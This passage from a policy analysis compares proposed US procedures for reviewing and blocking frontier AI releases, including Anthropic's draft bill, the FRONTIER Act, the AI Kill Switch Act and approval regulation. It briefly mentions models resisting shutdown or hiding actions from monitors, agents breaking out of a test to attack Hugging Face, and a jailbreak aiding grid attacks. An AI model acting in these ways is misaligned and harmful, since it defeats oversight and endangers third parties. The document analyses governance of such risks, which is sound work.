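The NSA both decides which models are covered and wants to use them. An agency in that position might favour a long period of exclusive access. If a model found a flaw in foreign software, the agency might prefer to exploit it quietly while the model's maker wanted it fixed. The NSA had similarly mixed motives over encryption exports in the 1990s.

For AI releases, this is so far only an opportunity for abuse. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for its own advantage. An agency that works with a model every day may also judge its dangers better than anyone else. But secrecy would hide any abuse. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, wants a civilian agency to do the job so that others can see and question its work.

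### Evaluators who depend on access

An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to soften its findings, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal for embedded evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without an invitation may lose access or face legal threats.

METR's record is some evidence against the worst fears of capture, because Anthropic gave METR more access after it criticised the company's risk report in May. The disputed firings at OpenAI may support those fears. As in the other cases, the evidence shows little beyond the opportunity for capture.

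### Defences and what they cost

Publication would help against all these forms of influence. Officials could describe the procedure with little risk to security if they kept the tests secret, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* argues. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government has refused to release even the procedure in the lawsuit over the framework, despite a September agreement with the plaintiff. It withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework and the one document it cited on its legal authority.

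One of its grounds for withholding the framework is an exemption for classified national security information. In August, however, an official had defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was "unclassified". No court has yet ruled on the exemptions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest limiting such disputes with a rule that officials could classify a record's contents but never its existence.

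Another defence is to separate the people who test a model from those who decide on its release. CAISI could report what it found, and a different office could decide whether the findings justified a delay. Testers would then have less reason to skew their results towards the decision they wanted. However, the process would take longer, and the deciding office might misunderstand a technical finding. Separation would also do little good if both offices answered to the same cabinet secretary, as CAISI and the export-control bureau do.

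Outside funding makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer, provided that its pay never depends on the result, a condition Brundage and colleagues insist on. But donors and governments have their own aims, and an evaluator funded by people who already think AI is too dangerous, or not dangerous at all, could be as biased as one paid by the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify.

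Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods between jobs, public registers of conflicts of interest, and lead auditors who hold no shares in the company they examine. They note, however, that many experts in the field hold such shares. Strict rules would help keep auditors from profiting from a favourable report, but would also exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

Deadlines protect companies against officials who delay a decision to gain leverage. The export rules also treat a department's failure to respond in time as consent. Under that default, a dangerous model could be approved automatically because the office reviewing it was understaffed. If silence counted as refusal instead, officials could block a release by doing nothing. Allowing officials a short extension when they give written reasons would reduce both risks, though a determined official could still ask for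 one every time.

Judicial review is the main protection against retaliation, because a judge can order the government to hand over its records, as happened in Anthropic's case over the Pentagon ban. But courts are slow, as the unfinished lawsuit over Fable 5 showed. A court would be useful against interventions that last two or three weeks only if it could hear the case within days or rule after the government has backed down.

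## Proposals for a published review procedure

By early December 2026, members of Congress, companies and advocacy groups had proposed several written procedures to replace the summer's case-by-case interventions, but none had become federal law. The proposals differ mainly in who has to act first. Some require the government to persuade a judge before it can block a model. Others let the government block a model first and defend the decision later, and still others require every developer to wait for permission before releasing one.

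### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other official could suspend a model. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

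Under these rules, Commerce could not have acted against Fable 5 as it did in June. It would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak put dozens of lives or $1 billion at imminent risk, whereas the demonstration Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor flaws. These rules would benefit Anthropic, but also any developer that had angered an official.

The rules would also make it hard to act on uncertain evidence, which is what pre-release tests usually produce. UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 completed a network attack once in ten attempts might justify a short delay, but it would hardly prove an imminent catastrophe. The draft also lists fewer dangers than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which warns that AI systems that automate AI research could amplify the other risks. Under the draft, the government could not block a model for that reason alone.

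Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that blocking a model would be much harder under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. He also objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides some state AI laws, which would not address either of Hashim's objections.

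### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The July text measures danger much as Anthropic's draft does, by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the Commerce Secretary could act first and face a court later:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
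2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it. The order can cover the whole model or only certain users or uses, and it can restrict development and internal use as well as release.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information it relied on, and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
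4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise.

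Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would carry up to 10 years in prison. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

This is a large improvement on the June letter, which gave no reasons and had no end date. But a court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the company challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, a judge might never examine the reasons for it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so a similar episode could still end without a ruling. The hearing is a weaker check than a court, because the Secretary may choose the officer who runs it.

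The July text would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. An official could try to avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as the fear of foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June. A court could also declare an informal request unauthorised, but a company in OpenAI's position might still prefer to comply.

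The largest developers would have to hire a verifier that Commerce has licensed. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. For a lesser failure, it could only recommend changes. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly argues that, under the bill as a whole, the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

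In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of its targets. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had already judged an earlier federal proposal to be the best safety framework yet, but harmful overall because it overrode state laws.

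Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the new version nor its two main competitors would override stronger state laws. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### A kill switch and a temporary power

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would require large companies that host advanced models to be able to cut off users or shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which could be a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

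The incident must happen outside structured testing, so a jailbreak that an evaluator finds before launch would not count. The bill is less clear about a model that breaks out of a test and attacks someone else, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in the summer. That attack began in a test, but Hugging Face's systems do not easily fit the bill's description of a "controlled environment".

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The order would have no expiry date, and penalties for disobeying it could reach $20 million a day.

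The Center for American Progress regards both bills as early attempts at a solution. It wants Congress to consider giving the executive branch a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. These protections would apply whatever law officials used, which would close the gap that the FRONTIER Act leaves for orders issued on other grounds. But the proposal contains no danger threshold, deadline or burden of proof. An override might also be hard to use, because the President could veto it and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

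Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune worked on a separate bill. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* thought it was the only one with a chance before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government the power to block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

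### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a developer must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, usually with the help of independent tests. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on three American precedents. The aviation regulator separately approves an aircraft's design and then its production. The drug regulator follows a medicine through several stages of research before anyone can sell it, and the nuclear regulator requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI regulator could require separate permission to train a model, offer hosted access and publish the weights. But companies often change hosted models and their filters, so the rules would have to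 define which changes need a new approval.

A release permit may be a prior restraint, where the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, but they accept some licensing schemes with clear limits, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think courts would probably allow a release permit on those terms. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could be open to challenge under the same test, because a company might have to wait 45 days before asking a court to review the evidence.

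These rules matter only if releasing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The *Bernstein* majority offers some support, because it protected source code but did not extend that protection to object code. Weights are more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model, so limits on hosted access might affect users' speech even if weights are not speech.

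The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle, because it leads courts to expect an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. An agency therefore could not safely base a licensing system on an old statute, but a law such as the MONITOR Act could authorise one.

Even with a new law, detailed rules might take so long to write that the models would have changed by the time the rules took effect. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to state when a developer becomes entitled to proceed, because that affects what kind of hearing the Constitution requires before the government refuses permission.

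| Design | Trigger | Decider | Standard of proof | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge | Commerce must make its case in court | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | A court decides before any block |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Nearly the same | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Commerce hearing, then federal court |
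| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | Determination that the incident occurred | None for the order | Reconsideration within five days; federal appeals court |
| Center for American Progress | A threat to national security | Executive branch | Not specified | Temporary, with no stated length | Courts, perhaps Congress |
| Approval regulation | Any planned release of a covered model | Regulator | Developer must show safety | For the statute to set | For the statute to set |

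### What could change without Congress

The White House could publish its existing framework without the test questions. A useful version would also fill the gaps in the public rules by naming who decides what happens after a test, setting a deadline for the NSA director and letting companies appeal to someone outside the review. The White House could also promise not to use export controls against a company merely for declining to take part. Without that promise, publishing the framework would clarify the process but make it hardly more voluntary. A later administration could withdraw the document, and under Executive Order 14409 a company could not sue to enforce it.

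Government buyers could require outside audits, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This requirement works best if it is published and applies to every seller, because a requirement aimed at one company could become a punishment like the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

Private verifiers could start work without a federal licence if an industry body or large customers agreed on standards for them. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that private verifiers would draw on the industry's specialists and their competitive incentives. Bullock fears that competition would lead to a race to the bottom. Which effect prevails depends on whether someone can remove a lenient verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could revoke such a verifier's licence, but a private body that depended on developers' fees might be reluctant to remove one.

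Companies could also promise to wait for an evaluator's report, which the White House task force's deadlines do not require. Under a strong pledge, a company would give the evaluator the final model and, say, ten working days to test it, and would publicly explain any decision to launch against the evaluator's advice. If competitors agreed to wait together so that none was put at a disadvantage, the agreement might raise antitrust problems.

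### A jailbreak five days before launch

Suppose a large developer plans to launch a hosted model on Monday 15 March. On Wednesday 10 March, its outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that makes the model help with attacks on electricity networks. The evaluator has tested such an attack only on a simulated network but thinks a real one could cause billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's draft gives an evaluator that considers the risk imminent 72 hours, until Saturday, to tell the Commerce Department. If the evaluator waits until then, government lawyers have the weekend to turn a simulation into evidence that will persuade a judge. The company may launch on Monday unless a court orders it not to. A false alarm would do little harm, because the judge would probably refuse to block the model. But if the finding is right, attackers may have the model for days before the court acts. An evaluator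 that won the contract by offering the cheapest check might also have missed the jailbreak.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the verifier has the same 72 hours, but the Secretary can stop the launch without going to court. Suppose the company receives the order on Sunday 14 March, fixes its filters by 18 March and asks Commerce to lift the order. Commerce then has until 1 April to answer. If it refuses, the provisional order can last until 28 April, and a final order could add another 90 days. A false alarm could therefore delay the launch by more than six weeks before the company could ask a court to review the evidence.

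The verifier also has a reason to report doubtful findings. Commerce must revoke the verifier's licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The order could still fail to cover a dangerous jailbreak that enabled many attacks, each causing $50 million in damage, because the threshold applies to a single incident.

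Under approval regulation, the regulator can stop the launch by not approving it, and the company has to show that its repair works. If the alarm is false, the delay could last as long as the statute allows. The regulator has little reason to hurry, since the public would blame it more for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a harmless one. If the evaluator misses the jailbreak, government approval may make customers trust the model too much. If the regulator had approved the model on 8 March, it would need a separate power to suspend that approval.

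### The case against a release gate

Opponents can fairly say that a review that can delay releases would mostly delay harmless models. Suppose that one frontier model in 50 is too dangerous to release, and that testers flag 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of harmless ones. Out of 50 models, they would flag about six, of which about five would be harmless. Defenders of the review have to argue that stopping the one dangerous model justifies five mistaken delays.

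A US review requirement can't stop people from downloading foreign models. If Chinese open-weight models stay six to ten months behind, delaying an American model gives defenders less than a year before attackers can run something similar. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but a slow regulator could use up the American lead without making anyone safer.

The power to approve releases would also be very valuable to whoever held it, and companies that needed the next approval would be careful about what they said. Appeals might be too slow to help much. Anthropic waited six months for a ruling that the Pentagon ban was unlawful, and a new model can lose most of its commercial lead in that time. A company facing a hostile regulator might therefore do better to give in, even if it would win in court.

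Supporters can answer that Commerce already used such a power in June, without a hearing or stated reasons. That is a good argument for limiting officials' power, but it doesn't show that every release should need permission. Congress could forbid export controls on hosted models without requiring permission for releases, though officials would then have fewer ways to respond to a real emergency. The case for requiring permission is strongest for open-weight models, but foreign developers could also replace those most easily.
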